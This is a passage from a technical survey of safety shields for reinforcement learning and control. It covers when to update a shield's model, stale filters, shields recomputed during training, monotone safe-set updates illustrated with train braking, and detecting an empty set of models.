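A fixed model lets engineers test the exact filter they will install. If they choose the sample size in advance, they can use an ordinary confidence interval instead of the confidence sequences that repeated updating requires. The filter's behaviour is also reproducible, so after an accident, investigators can enter the same state and get the same list of permitted actions. With an evolving model, they first have to find out which version was running at the time and what data had gone into it.

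A fixed model is also unaffected by bad data that arrive after it is frozen. A loose sensor that records every fall as a safe crossing will steadily lower an evolving model's estimate of p until the filter allows the short route. An attacker who can tamper with the records could do the same on purpose.

A fixed model, however, keeps its initial errors. Few warehouses could collect 30,000 clean samples of every dangerous step before opening, so a filter built on a fixed model is usually either cautious or unproven.

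A compromise is to let the model learn in the background and release it in versions. *Physical AI* calls for validating a revised model before release, so the robot then uses a series of fixed models, each with its own tests. How often a new version can come out depends largely on how long it takes to check. Heck and colleagues computed the lowest achievable risks in models with up to 87,000 states in less than a second, so a warehouse with a model of that size could rerun the calculation every night, though physical trials with the new filter would take far longer.

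### How a stale filter fails

An old filter can remain valid after the model is revised. If a robust shield's ranges contained the true probabilities and the environment is stationary, the ranges still contain them. Each action the shield allowed therefore still has an acceptable risk, whatever the newer estimates are, although the shield is stricter than it needs to be. A shield computed from a single estimate of each probability lacks this guarantee. If the environment has changed, even a robust shield's ranges may be wrong.

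The most obvious way an old filter can fail is by permitting a dangerous action. The action may have been dangerous all along, with the evidence arriving only after the filter was computed, or it may have become dangerous since. In *Fear Field*, Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of a sudden change. A simulated robot learned to cross a grid of 100 squares, 16 of them holes, while a shield used a small neural network to predict where each action would take it. For the first 350 episodes, each action moved the robot one square, and it never fell into a hole. The researchers then made each action move it two squares. The network still predicted one, so the shield checked the wrong square for holes, and the robot fell into them until retraining corrected the network.

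Over the whole test, the robot reached unsafe states 0.016% of the time with the shield, against 0.77% without one. This average understates how often the stale shield failed, because it includes the long first phase, when the robot never fell. A version that kept the robot further from the holes whenever a prediction turned out wrong cut the figure to 0.0018%.

Updating also failed in 2 of 50 trials. After the original rules returned, the robot kept moving into an unsafe state and so never collected the data that would have corrected its model. A fixed model of the original rules would have been wrong throughout the slippery period but right again once those rules returned.

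A stale filter can also block safe actions. If a carpenter puts a rail along the stairwell, an old filter may still make the robot take the longer route. Usually this only delays the robot, but if forklifts have started to use the longer route, the filter diverts the robot from a safe path to a dangerous one.

The most awkward failure occurs when a new filter takes over in a state where no action passes its test. Suppose the robot enters the forklift aisle while the estimated risk is 0.05% per step, and halfway along, the software revises the estimate to 0.15%. The remaining 50 steps now carry a risk of 7.2%, so no action passes the 5% test. The new filter would have blocked the robot from entering the aisle, but the robot is already there. The next move is the same whether forklift traffic has just tripled or was always this heavy, but the journey so far was as safe as the old filter guaranteed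 only if the traffic has just tripled.

The fallback rule then applies, but it works badly here. Driving on is the safest choice, but waiting for one step first raises the risk by only 0.14 points, well within the margin κ of one point. The shield therefore permits the robot to wait, and does so again at the next step. With a margin of 0.1 points, the robot would have to keep moving. Some designs avoid the problem by never removing a state from the safe set.

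### While the new filter is not ready

A new filter takes time to compute. Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues point out that earlier work on building a new shield for a changed environment had not examined what happens to the agent in the meantime.

Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, studied this interval with simulated quadcopters in wind. Their filter computes a safe set from which the drone can avoid the floor, the walls and excessive speed, even in the worst wind within assumed limits. The method also yields smaller nested sets, and the drone can stay inside any of them as long as the limits hold there. When the drone measures wind above these limits, it retreats to a smaller set that excludes the places where the wind exceeds them, and waits there while the software learns the new wind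 and computes a new safe set.

For a drone model with ten state variables, a direct computation would have been infeasible. Splitting the problem into three smaller ones brought a recomputation down to 3.1 hours on a 2015 laptop. Starting from the old safe set reduced that to 22 minutes, and solving on a coarse grid before refining the answer reduced it to about 2 minutes. An update took 3.4 minutes on average when the same computer also had to fly the simulated drone and learn the wind, which is a long delay if the drone has to hover in a corner until the update finishes.

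Faster computation shortens only part of the wait. In a simpler test with two state variables, Herbert and colleagues cut the computation from 2.4 seconds to 0.7, but the drone resumed its task hardly any sooner, because collecting data and fitting the wind model took most of the time. They then learned from the new model that the wind was blowing upwards and helping keep the drone off the floor, so it could safely fly low again. The retreat had been unnecessary, though nobody could have known that beforehand.

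Such a retreat is possible only if the old limits still hold in some smaller set that the drone can reach. Halfway down the forklift aisle, the drone has no such set to retreat to. Stopping is not always safe either. *Physical AI* gives the example of a legged robot that falls over if it freezes in mid-stride.

The survey adds that an old guarantee holds only under its original assumptions, and that better task performance is not evidence of safety. It recommends that, for every update, engineers identify which estimates, assumptions about dynamics and conditions for intervention have changed, and repeat the checks that depended on them. They should test the updated policy together with its monitor, filter and fallback, because updating one can make another work less well. For example, a revised model may predict risks correctly but make an alarm go off too late if the alarm's threshold was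 set for the old predictions. Reinstalling the previous version may not restore the previous behaviour, because the robot's wheels and the warehouse floor may have changed since.

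## Recomputing the shield while the model is being learned

Testing every new version of a filter before release suits a warehouse that updates its model once a month. An agent learning a task from scratch gathers data much faster, and its software can recompute the shield many times within one training run. Brorholt and colleagues built and tested a system that does this. The main difficulty is that the shield affects which actions the agent tries, and therefore which data are used to compute the next shield.

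### The training loop

Brorholt and colleagues want few accidents during training, a high reward, and a final policy that meets the safety limit. Avoiding accidents conflicts with the other two aims, because an agent sometimes has to take a risk to discover a faster or safer route.

They assume that the environment is stationary. The software starts with a list of the states, including which ones are unsafe, and of every possible transition, but without any of the transition probabilities. In the warehouse, the list would include the short route ending at the foot of the stairs, and the software would have to learn how often that happens. The agent also begins every episode in the same initial state, so it cannot jump to a state where data are scarce.

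Training then works as follows:

1. Before the first episode, the software computes a model from its prior assumptions alone, and a shield from that model.
2. At 95% of steps, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-learning score among those the shield permits. At the other 5%, it picks at random from all the actions, including blocked ones.
3. After each step, the software adds the transition to its counts and adjusts the agent's scores.
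4. After every u episodes, it re-estimates the probabilities from all the counts so far and recomputes the shield. Training then continues under the new shield.

By default, u is 1,000, and the shield assumes the worst case within linearly updating intervals and limits risk over the next 100 steps to 5%. The software never discards old counts, which is appropriate only because the environment doesn't change. No statistical guarantee covers the whole series of shields, so the case for the method rests on experiments. Linearly updating intervals have no such guarantee, and the version with Hoeffding intervals reuses its full error allowance at each update.

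### Five simulated environments

Besides the crossroads, the experiments use four environments. In "aircraft", the agent must avoid a plane that changes altitude at random. In "antlion", an ant walks round a stationary predator and is more likely to slip towards it the closer it gets. "Sinkholes" has several goals and several holes on slippery ground. In "gravity", the agent visits a series of checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in. Later checkpoints are riskier, and the agent can leave early through an exit. The environments have between 202 and 2,000 states.

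Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations and ran each one 100 times. They compared their learned shield with a shield that used the true probabilities, and with an unshielded agent that was only penalized for accidents. In most environments, the learned shield led to about as many accidents during training as the shield that used the true probabilities. The unshielded agent was generally less safe.

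The gap was widest in gravity. The unshielded agent's final policy had an accident in 99.2% of episodes, because frequent rewards outweighed even a strong penalty. The rate was 4.5% with a shield that used the true probabilities and 3.9% with the learned shield. The average reward was 30.35 without a shield, 19.86 with the true probabilities and 8.27 with the learned shield. The learned shield was therefore as safe as the one that used the true probabilities, but the agent earned less than half as much reward with it. These accident rates cover only the final policies, not accidents during training.

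In the aircraft environment, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, despite the 5% limit. Most of the time no action met the limit, so the shield used its fallback rule, which permits actions whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

The same rule helps explain what happened at the first update. Before any data arrive, a worst-case shield typically rates every action as unsafe, so the fallback rule applies. If all the actions look about equally bad, they fall within the one-point margin and the shield permits them all, so an extremely cautious model can produce a shield that blocks very little.

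After 1,000 episodes, the first shield based on data replaced the earlier one, and rewards dropped in antlion, sinkholes and gravity. The agent had learned its policy under a different set of permitted actions, although the environment was the same. Rewards recovered as the policy adapted. After one or two updates, most decisions passed the 5% test, except in aircraft, where the other plane's movements took longer to learn. Shields with Hoeffding intervals also sometimes failed to become precise enough, because they need more data.

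Crossroads shows a different limitation. With a horizon of 100 steps or more, the agent always ended up on the safe road, with a reward of 5.12 and no accidents. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, it took the other road, with a reward of 9.57 and accidents in 40.1% of episodes. If the danger were spread evenly over that road's 100 steps, the risk would be about 0.5% per step, and a 12-step horizon would already show a risk of 6%. Most of the danger is therefore probably near the end of the road, beyond the shorter horizons. More data would not have helped, because a shield with an exact model and the same horizon would also have missed it.

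In gravity, extending the horizon from 6 to 200 steps cut the accident rate from 47.1% to 1.5%, but it also cut the average reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

### How often to update

More frequent updates let the shield use new data sooner, but they did not reliably make the final policy safer. The table gives the final policy's average reward, then the share of its episodes that were unsafe. Crossroads is missing because its result was the same at every update frequency.

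| Environment | Every 250 episodes | Every 500 | Every 1,000 | Every 1,500 | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94; 12.9% | 14.99; 10.5% | 14.89; 8.3% | 14.81; 7.8% | 14.72; 7.0% |
| Antlion | −10.74; 9.7% | −10.46; 11.0% | 5.27; 4.5% | 6.17; 3.7% | 6.06; 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 78.71; 5.4% | 84.78; 4.1% | 57.05; 3.6% | 54.40; 3.6% | 57.93; 3.6% |
| Gravity | −2.32; 0.0% | 2.95; 1.9% | 8.27; 3.9% | 11.02; 3.5% | 12.92; 8.2% |

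Updating every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 nearly doubled the accident rate in aircraft and more than doubled it in antlion. In gravity, the more frequent updates eliminated accidents, but the reward fell below zero. Each step there carries a small penalty, so the agent was probably leaving early without collecting much. In sinkholes, frequent updates raised both the reward and the accident rate.

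Brorholt and colleagues conclude that no single update frequency is best. One likely reason is that u also sets the length of the first phase, when the shield blocks little. With u = 250, the first shield based on data takes effect after 250 episodes, when the agent may have found only one poor route. With u = 2,000, the agent has eight times as long to explore, which may lead it to a better route or, as in gravity, to a more rewarding but more dangerous one. The experiments changed the length of the first phase and the frequency of later updates together. A test that varied only the later updates would show which matters more.

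### How a shield limits its own data

A worst-case shield treats an action as dangerous either because the agent has had accidents with it or because the agent has hardly tried it. Blocking the action makes sense after accidents, but if the agent has hardly tried it, blocking also prevents the agent from collecting the data that might show the action to be safe.

Suppose the warehouse has two routes past stairwells, and the software uses the default intervals from these experiments. The robot has taken the first route 1,000 times and fallen 40 times, so the interval for its risk of falling there has an upper end of 4.95%. It has taken the second route 50 times without falling, and the upper end there is 9.1%. A filter with a 5% limit allows the first route and blocks the second, although the second has the better record. The robot then keeps using the first route, so the interval for the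 second does not narrow.

Similarly, in aircraft, the agent visited high-reward states more often, which narrowed their ranges and made them look safer than less familiar ones. The shield then kept the agent on an imperfect route, even where a safer one might have existed. Worst-case shields therefore did not always lead to safer policies than best-case shields, which allow an action until the data suggest it is unsafe.

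In antlion, Brorholt and colleagues also mapped where agents went during a run of 10,000 episodes. Agents with worst-case shields reached the goal along a few narrow paths, while an agent whose shield used the true probabilities explored more widely around its path. An agent whose shield used single estimates with a strong prior hardly ever left the area around the starting point.

Random exploration ignores the shield in their method because, when they restricted it to permitted actions, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new once the shield had found an acceptable route. That route was good enough in some environments, but in antlion and gravity the restriction kept the agent from finding better ones.

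The drawback is that the agent knowingly takes blocked actions. At a fork with two routes, a robot that moves at random 5% of the time takes a blocked route on 2.5% of trips. If the true risk of a fall is 2%, an exact (Clopper–Pearson) bound drops below the 5% limit after just over 200 crossings, which means about 8,000 trips and about four falls. If the true risk is 8%, the same number of trips leads to about 16 falls on a route that was correctly blocked.

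In longer tasks, almost every episode includes a random move. An agent that takes 100 steps makes five on average and has a 99.4% chance of making at least one. The shield would allow some of these moves, but a single move that it would block can send an agent standing next to a hole into it. Even a shield computed from the true probabilities therefore cannot guarantee safety while the agent trains with random moves.

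Brorholt and colleagues suggest directing these moves towards states and actions with little data, so that each risk yields more information. They also suggest starting with an optimistic shield and tightening it gradually. They have tested neither idea. The optimistic start would shift more of the accidents to the beginning of training, so it suits a cheap robot better than an aircraft.

### Policies that rely on the shield

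When a shield blocks a dangerous action, the agent never receives the penalty for taking it. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) studied how this affects agents learning a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Shields improved performance during learning, but in most experiments the final policies were less safe than those of agents trained without a shield. Giving the agent a negative reward for each blocked action did not solve the problem. The results suggest that the shield has to stay in place after training.

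This dependence makes errors in a recomputed shield more serious. If an update wrongly allows a dangerous route, a policy trained with the shield may take it immediately, because it has never been penalized for doing so. Unshielded random moves reduce this risk a little, since they expose the agent to some of the penalties.

The same study describes a way to spread the recomputation over time. While the agent is on its way to its next decision, the software checks only the states the agent could reach at that point, rather than every state in advance. For example, if a robot is driving down a corridor, the software has until the robot reaches the end to work out which turnings are safe. The Snake experiments used a given model, but software could run the same check on its latest estimate at every decision, so the shield would never lag behind the estimate. The method has no upper limit on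 computing time, so it suits only settings where the agent can safely wait for an answer.

### Earlier adaptive shields

Brorholt and colleagues keep all their data because they assume a fixed world. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) instead assumes that the world changes, and uses shields to correct traffic lights when traffic patterns shift. Its model describes the number of cars waiting on each road and the controller's current command. Software updates the probabilities continually, giving older observations less weight, and recomputes the shield every 500 seconds after a longer initial period.

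These shields minimised the combined penalties for unequal queues and for each time the shield overruled the controller, but did not enforce a limit on risk. In one simulation, the controller alternated the lights every 20 seconds. After 500 seconds, the share of cars arriving on one road jumped to 65%, and long queues built up. The shields cut waiting times by orders of magnitude. They did the same at six junctions in a simulated part of Helsinki when a closed section of highway sent cars onto smaller roads.

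The software also had to revise the list of states. At first, the model treated any queue of more than three cars as a queue of three, so it could not represent the long queues that would have justified overruling the controller. Shields with a high penalty for interference therefore had little effect until several updates had raised the model's maximum queue length.

In the main traffic experiment, each new observation multiplied the weight of earlier observations of the same state and action by 0.3, so in the long run the latest observation accounts for 70% of the estimate. This works for balancing queues, but it would be dangerous at the stairwell. A fall would raise the estimated risk to at least 70%, but three safe crossings could lower it to about 2%, and a filter with a 5% limit would then allow the route.

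Recomputing was fast enough to run during operation because Pranger and colleagues modelled the controller's behaviour with probabilities instead of treating it as an opponent. Their calculation took 0.16 seconds for queues of up to nine cars, while an earlier method that assumed worst-case behaviour from the controller took 632 seconds. The feedback problem is also milder at a junction than at a stairwell, since cars keep arriving whatever the lights show.

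*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption that the software knows the possible transitions, and starts without any MDP. The software infers both the states and the transition probabilities from records of what the agent did and observed, computes a shield from the result, and repeats this as the agent explores further. It treats actions that the agent has never tried as harmless during training, so that lack of data alone does not block them, but as unsafe in the final shield.

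This method explores randomly only among the actions the shield allows. If an action goes wrong on its first few tries through bad luck, the shield could keep blocking it, and no further data would correct the estimate.

That problem does not arise in a deterministic system, where a single failure is conclusive. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, assume that the agent's action and the environment's observable response together determine what happens next. Their software builds a model by merging situations that seem to behave alike, so if hitting a wall in one place was bad, the shield can block a similar move elsewhere before the agent has tried it. Like Tappler and colleagues, they let the agent try actions for which the model has no data.

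The standard algorithm merges two situations unless the data contradict the merge. Merging too readily would make the shield block harmless actions, especially early on, when there is little evidence to tell situations apart. Waga and colleagues therefore changed the algorithm to require a long enough sequence of matching behaviour before merging.

They tested their shield on seven simulated tasks, with 30 runs of each. In every task it reduced the number of training episodes with undesired behaviour, by about 77% in a car-racing game but only about 20% (from 6,996 to 5,623) in a small gridworld with two robots. In a taxi game, the final policies completed every test episode safely, compared with 57% without a shield. In the gridworld, however, the shield lowered the share of safe test episodes from 80% to 73%, probably because it had also blocked useful exploration. Learning the models and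 computing the shields lengthened a run by up to about two and a half hours.

Waga and colleagues acknowledge that their shield may keep the training data incomplete forever. They prove that the shield still eventually blocks all unsafe actions if the agent keeps exploring until it has tried everything the shield permits and episodes are long enough to reach every state. This guarantee holds only in the limit, after the agent has made enough mistakes for the model to learn from.

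### Collecting the data first

The feedback disappears if data collection ends before the shield is computed. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) start from a fixed record of an existing policy's behaviour. They use Hoeffding's inequality to compute ranges for the transition probabilities, derive a worst-case shield from those ranges once, and then search for a better policy without further interaction with the environment.

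Like Brorholt and colleagues, who adapted this shield for online learning, they assume that the possible transitions and the unsafe states are known. They prove that if every state has an action that meets the risk limit, then with a chosen probability (90% in their experiments), every action the shield permits also meets the limit under the true probabilities. The limit again covers only future risk.

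A single computation avoids the error of reusing the same allowance at every update. A smaller problem remains, which confidence sequences would solve: outcomes can still affect how many crossings are recorded, for example if a robot stops work after a fall.

The shield is useful offline because existing methods for improving a policy often rely too heavily on the old one. A common method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, changes the policy only for actions that appear often enough in the data, so if the old policy was unsafe in a rarely visited state, the new one will be too. Galesloot and colleagues first remove from the old policy the actions that the shield blocks, and divide their probability equally among the permitted ones.

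The experiments covered four simulated problems, with 1,000 repetitions for each amount of data. The shield helped most when data were scarce. In a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, the average result of the worst 1% of shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs, at every amount of data. With large datasets, shielded and unshielded methods performed about equally well. On a simulated frozen lake with little data, the shielded policies stayed out of the holes but did not reach the goal. An agent with a fixed dataset cannot find out whether such caution is necessary.

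Offline learning also leaves open how to collect the data safely, which is Brorholt and colleagues' main objection to it. In these tests, the policies that collected the data chose actions at random half the time in three problems and 95% of the time in the fourth, where a boat tries to get as close as possible to the edge of a waterfall. Such random behavior is harmless in a simulation. Offline shielding is most attractive where suitable records already exist, for example from years of human operation. But these records may contain little about actions that careful operators avoided, and a worst-case shield will tend to block those actions as long as the data stay the same.

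## Updates that can only enlarge the safe set

After a model update, the warehouse robot can be halfway down the forklift aisle in a state where the new shield permits no action. Some filters prevent this by allowing only monotone updates, in which new data can reclassify an unsafe state as safe but never the reverse. A system in the safe set before an update therefore stays in it afterwards.

A safe set that never shrinks is not enough to make a filter safe, because a filter that ignored all evidence of danger would have one too. A sound design keeps a set of models that contains the true one, and only ever removes models from it. A state counts as safe if a single plan works under every model in the set. Removing models cannot invalidate such a plan, and it may add plans that failed only under the removed models.

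The drawback is that the filter must start out cautious. For the aisle, the initial set would have to include a collision risk of 0.15% per step, so the filter would keep the robot out until data ruled out that risk.

### A train and its brakes

A train moving at speed v with braking rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. Suppose it is travelling at 20 m/s and its brakes are known only to deliver at least 0.5 m/s². It might then need 400 m to stop, so the filter makes it brake 400 m before the point it must not pass. If measurements later show that the brakes deliver at least 0.8 m/s², 250 m is enough and the train may brake later. But if the guaranteed rate then fell back to 0.5 m/s² while the train was 300 m from that point and still travelling at 20 m/s, even braking immediately might not stop it in time.

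Suppose rain cuts the true braking rate to 0.4 m/s². The train now needs 500 m to stop, but the filter still lets it wait until 250 m before the stopping point to brake. It passes that point at 14 m/s and comes to rest 250 m beyond it. The original bound of 0.5 m/s² would also have been too high, but the overrun would have been only 100 m.

In lighter rain, with a true rate of 0.6, the train needs 333 m to stop. The original filter would have stopped it with 67 m to spare, while the updated one lets it overrun by 83 m. The gap between the guaranteed rate and the true one was meant only to cover ignorance about the brakes, but it had also protected the train against changes in the weather, and learning more about the brakes removed that protection.

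### Ruling out models and keeping a backup plan

Didier and colleagues built a filter of this kind for systems whose next state depends linearly on the current state x and the control input u. Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control*, assume that the unknown parameters θ lie in a known starting set Θ₀ and that random disturbances never leave a known set W. After each step, the software finds the parameters that could explain what happened, and keeps only those that were still possible before:

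Δₖ = {θ : xₖ − A(θ)xₖ₋₁ − B(θ)uₖ₋₁ ∈ W}

Θₖ = Θₖ₋₁ ∩ Δₖ

The matrices A(θ) and B(θ) describe how the state and the input affect the next state.

The train's brakes are a simpler example. Suppose the braking rate is between 0.5 and 1.0, and each measurement of it is off by at most 0.1. A reading of 0.75 means the rate is between 0.65 and 0.85. A second reading of 0.9 means it is between 0.8 and 1.0, so only 0.8 to 0.85 remains. The two readings have raised the guaranteed minimum rate from 0.5 to 0.8. There is no error probability to divide among the updates, but the guarantee depends on the 0.1 limit being correct. If the second reading was off by 0.2, the software may have permanently ruled out the true rate.

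The filter also needs a backup plan, an idea borrowed from the predictive safety filter. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, compare such a filter to a driver-assistance system that can overrule a student driver. At every step, the filter searches for a short sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the one the agent proposed, and which ends in a terminal safe set, where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the train, that set could be the states in which it is standing still before the stopping point.

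In the adaptive version, the plan has to work for every parameter in Θₖ and every disturbance in W. To check this, the filter computes a "tube", a series of regions, one for each future step, that contain every state the system could be in at that step. If the whole tube stays within the limits and ends in the terminal safe set, the filter applies the plan's first action. Otherwise it keeps following the last plan that passed, and switches to the terminal controller when that plan runs out.

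The proof relies on the parameter set never growing. Suppose the filter found a plan at step k. The true parameters are in Θₖ, so the next state lies inside the tube. At step k + 1 the parameter set is the same or smaller, so the rest of the old plan still works for every parameter value in it. Even if the search for a new plan fails, the system can follow the old one to safety. If the set could grow, the old plan might fail for one of the added values.

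The terminal safe set can grow for the same reason. Once the filter has found a plan from some state, that state remains safe under all later models, so future plans may end there.

Didier and colleagues tested the filter on simulated chains of masses joined by springs of unknown stiffness. In a 30-second run with three masses, the filter prevented all violations of the limits, and learning enlarged the set of states with a valid plan by 21%. With eight masses, which have 16 state variables, the set grew from about 24% of the permitted volume to 48%, and to 53% when the terminal set was enlarged as well. Each decision took an average of 6 milliseconds for three masses and 340 milliseconds for eight. The control step was 200 milliseconds, so the larger system could not have run in real time on that computer.

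Each intersection can also add faces to the parameter set, which slows the planner. A common remedy is to replace the set with the smallest box that contains it. *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2025) computes this box from the previous box and a fixed number of recent measurements.

Some estimators produce successive parameter sets that are not nested. Didier and colleagues suggest adopting a new set only if it is a subset of the old one. This is risky with ordinary confidence sets, because any one of them can exclude the true parameter, and the rule never restores it. Confidence sequences avoid this problem because, with the stated probability, all their sets contain the true parameter simultaneously, and so does their intersection.

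### Bounds as parameters of a proof

A planner that recomputes a tube at every step needs a lot of computation while the system runs. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) moves most of the work to the design stage. An engineer writes a controller whose rules contain bounds on the unknown quantities, and proves that the controller is safe for any valid values of those bounds. The software can then insert better values during operation without a new proof.

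In one of their train models, the actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown. If B is the strongest braking command, θ_low a lower bound on θ and φ_high an upper bound on φ, the guaranteed braking rate is θ_low·B − φ_high. The train at position x can stop before the end point e if:

x + v² / (2(θ_low·B − φ_high)) ≤ e

With B = 1, bounds of 0.7 and 0.2 give the guaranteed rate of 0.5 from the example above, and bounds of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.8. The controller also allows for the distance the train covers before its next decision. If the train accelerated at 1 m/s² for one second, it would travel 20.5 m and reach 21 m/s. With a guaranteed rate of 0.8, the shield therefore permits this acceleration only if at least 296 m remain.

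The engineer has to prove that the condition above implies safety, that every permitted action preserves the condition, and that at least one permitted action always exists. The condition must also be monotone, meaning that tightening a bound can only make it easier to satisfy. It is monotone here because a higher θ_low or a lower φ_high shortens the guaranteed braking distance.

The bounds come from noisy measurements, so each has a small probability of being wrong. Engineers set a safety budget, the total probability of failure they accept, and every statistical update uses part of it. Suppose measurements of the braking rate have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an update uses 10⁻⁸ of the budget. A single measurement then needs a margin of 0.56, while the average of 100 needs only 0.056. If that average is 0.86, the guaranteed rate is 0.80. A budget of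 10⁻⁷ allows ten such updates. When the budget runs out, the bounds stop improving but remain valid as long as the unknown quantities stay the same.

A learned policy can decide when to update, how much budget to use and which measurements to combine. Its inputs can include which measurements are available but not their values, and the software never uses a measurement in more than one control cycle. These restrictions prevent the policy from discarding unfavourable readings and keeping the one that makes the brakes look best. The guarantee still holds if the policy makes a mistake, although the mistake can waste the budget.

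The framework also covers quantities that vary with position, such as the slope of a track. If the slope's effect on acceleration changes by at most k per metre, a measurement at one point also bounds the effect elsewhere, and the bound loosens by k for each metre from that point. This loosening cannot leave the train without a safe action, because the proof already accounts for it.

The four case studies involved a train that repeatedly crosses a hill, a train on varied tracks, a robot that looks for a bridge at night, and an aircraft that avoids another. The aircraft's shield at first treats the other plane as an adversary, then allows gentler manoeuvres once it establishes that the other plane follows the standard avoidance rules. The table shows average rewards after training and the unshielded agent's crashes during training.

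| Task | Reward, no shield | Reward, shield with improving bounds | Reward, shield with fixed bounds | Crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train, irregular track, accurate sensor | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train, smoother track, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot and bridge | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

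Neither kind of shielded agent ever crashed. All the agents had the same kind of inferred knowledge, so the two shields' results differ because only the one with improving bounds used it to relax its restrictions. The robot with fixed bounds never learned to cross the river, because its shield could not use the bridge's position. The robot with improving bounds learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge.

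The results are averages over only three random seeds, and no experiment of this size could confirm a failure probability of 10⁻⁷. The evidence for that figure is the proof, which is only as reliable as the engineer's model. The case studies required proofs of 32 statements, 27 of which needed little or no human help. Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour. Shielding took less than 15% of training time.

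In all the tasks except the train on the hill, the unknown quantities could differ between episodes, so the software returned to the original wide bounds at the start of each episode. It could also reset a train's bounds every morning at the station, but not while the train is moving at 20 m/s with 300 m to go.

### Learning in one continuous run

Many methods for safe exploration rely on such restarts, but the method in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, September 2025) does not. It models the unknown dynamics with Gaussian processes and keeps every function that has stayed within the confidence bounds at every update so far. The functions kept after each update form a set that plays the role of Θₖ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics are in all of these sets.

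At each step, the software looks for a plan that returns to a known safe set under every remaining model. Among such plans, it prefers one that, under at least one model, passes through a state where the predictions are still uncertain. If the system reaches that state, it collects the intended data. If it ends up far from the predicted path, the model must have been wrong somewhere along the way, so those measurements are informative too. The system must always be able to return to the safe set, but it rarely has to because it normally replans as soon as it has new data.

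Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with the same probability, the system stays safe throughout and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time. The proof relies on strong assumptions. The true dynamics must not change over time and must be smooth in a precise sense, with a known limit on their complexity. The noise must have a known maximum. The system must also start in a set where a known controller keeps it safe under every model, and this set may grow but never shrink.

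In simulations of a racing car and a drone, the method's total tracking error, measured against an agent that knew the exact dynamics, was about a tenth of the error of a method that never learned and of one that explored for the first 500 or 1,000 steps before attempting the task. Computing a control sequence for the car took about 32 milliseconds, which was possible because the software checked a finite sample of models instead of the whole set.

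### A fixed route back to safety

Recovery-based shielding lets the model change more freely but keeps the backup controller fixed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) assumes that engineers supply this controller and an invariant set, a region that the system never leaves once inside while the controller is running. Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took the action and the backup controller then took over for N steps. It permits the action only if the predicted states stay within the safety limits and reach the invariant set with high enough probability. Otherwise, the backup controller acts immediately.

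The software refits its Gaussian processes as data arrive, but their uncertainty does not necessarily shrink, so a state that passed an earlier check may fail a later one. The guarantee therefore relies on the previous check. If the earlier model was well calibrated and the environment has not changed, the backup controller can still bring the system back with the specified probability. The risks allowed at each step add up, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ per step over 1,000 steps guarantees safety with a probability of at least 90%. The proof also assumes that the predicted states are close to normally distributed.

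At the end of training, the shielded agents were safe in every test, across five runs in each of ten simulated environments. Some violations occurred early in training because the models were not yet well calibrated. The full version of the paper describes a training loop that starts from random experience, so the models initially have little basis for reliable predictions.

One of the ten was Hopper, a one-legged robot with 11 observed variables. It never fell and earned the full reward for staying upright, but only because the shield overrode the agent with the backup controller at every step. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that practical performance depends on the quality of that controller and the size of the invariant set. Neither improves with data in their method, and a change in the environment could invalidate both the controller and the set.

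### When no model is left

Suppose the software has narrowed the train's braking rate to between 0.8 and 0.85, and a new reading is 0.58. With an error of at most 0.1, the rate must be between 0.48 and 0.68. This range doesn't overlap with the old one, so no model fits all the data.

If the true value is fixed and the intervals form a confidence sequence with error probability α, the set becomes empty with probability less than α, as *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) notes. An empty set is therefore strong evidence that some assumption is false, but it does not show that the world has changed. Wet rails could empty the set, but so could a faulty sensor or a badly chosen limit on measurement error.

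An empty set of models is also dangerous if the programmers have not planned for it. The filter permits an action if it is safe under every remaining model. When no models remain, this condition is trivially true of every action, so the filter would let the train accelerate. The software has to test explicitly for an empty set and treat it as an alarm.

A non-empty set does not prove that the true model is still in it. If the true braking rate drops to 0.72 and the readings stay between 0.70 and 0.74, they remain compatible with a rate of 0.8. The train now needs 278 m to stop, but the filter allows only 250 m and raises no alarm. Didier and colleagues' filter is better protected because it measures the state exactly and plans for the worst disturbance. As long as some model in the set explains the latest step, the system is still inside the tube, even if the environment has changed. The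 set becomes empty at the first step outside the tube, but by then there may be no safe plan left.

For statistical bounds, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, use the empty intersection to detect changes. Their method starts a new confidence sequence at every observation and raises an alarm when the sequences no longer share any value. Sequences started after a change use only data from after it, so they converge on the new value fastest. If nothing changes, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α observations, or 1,000 for α = 0.001.

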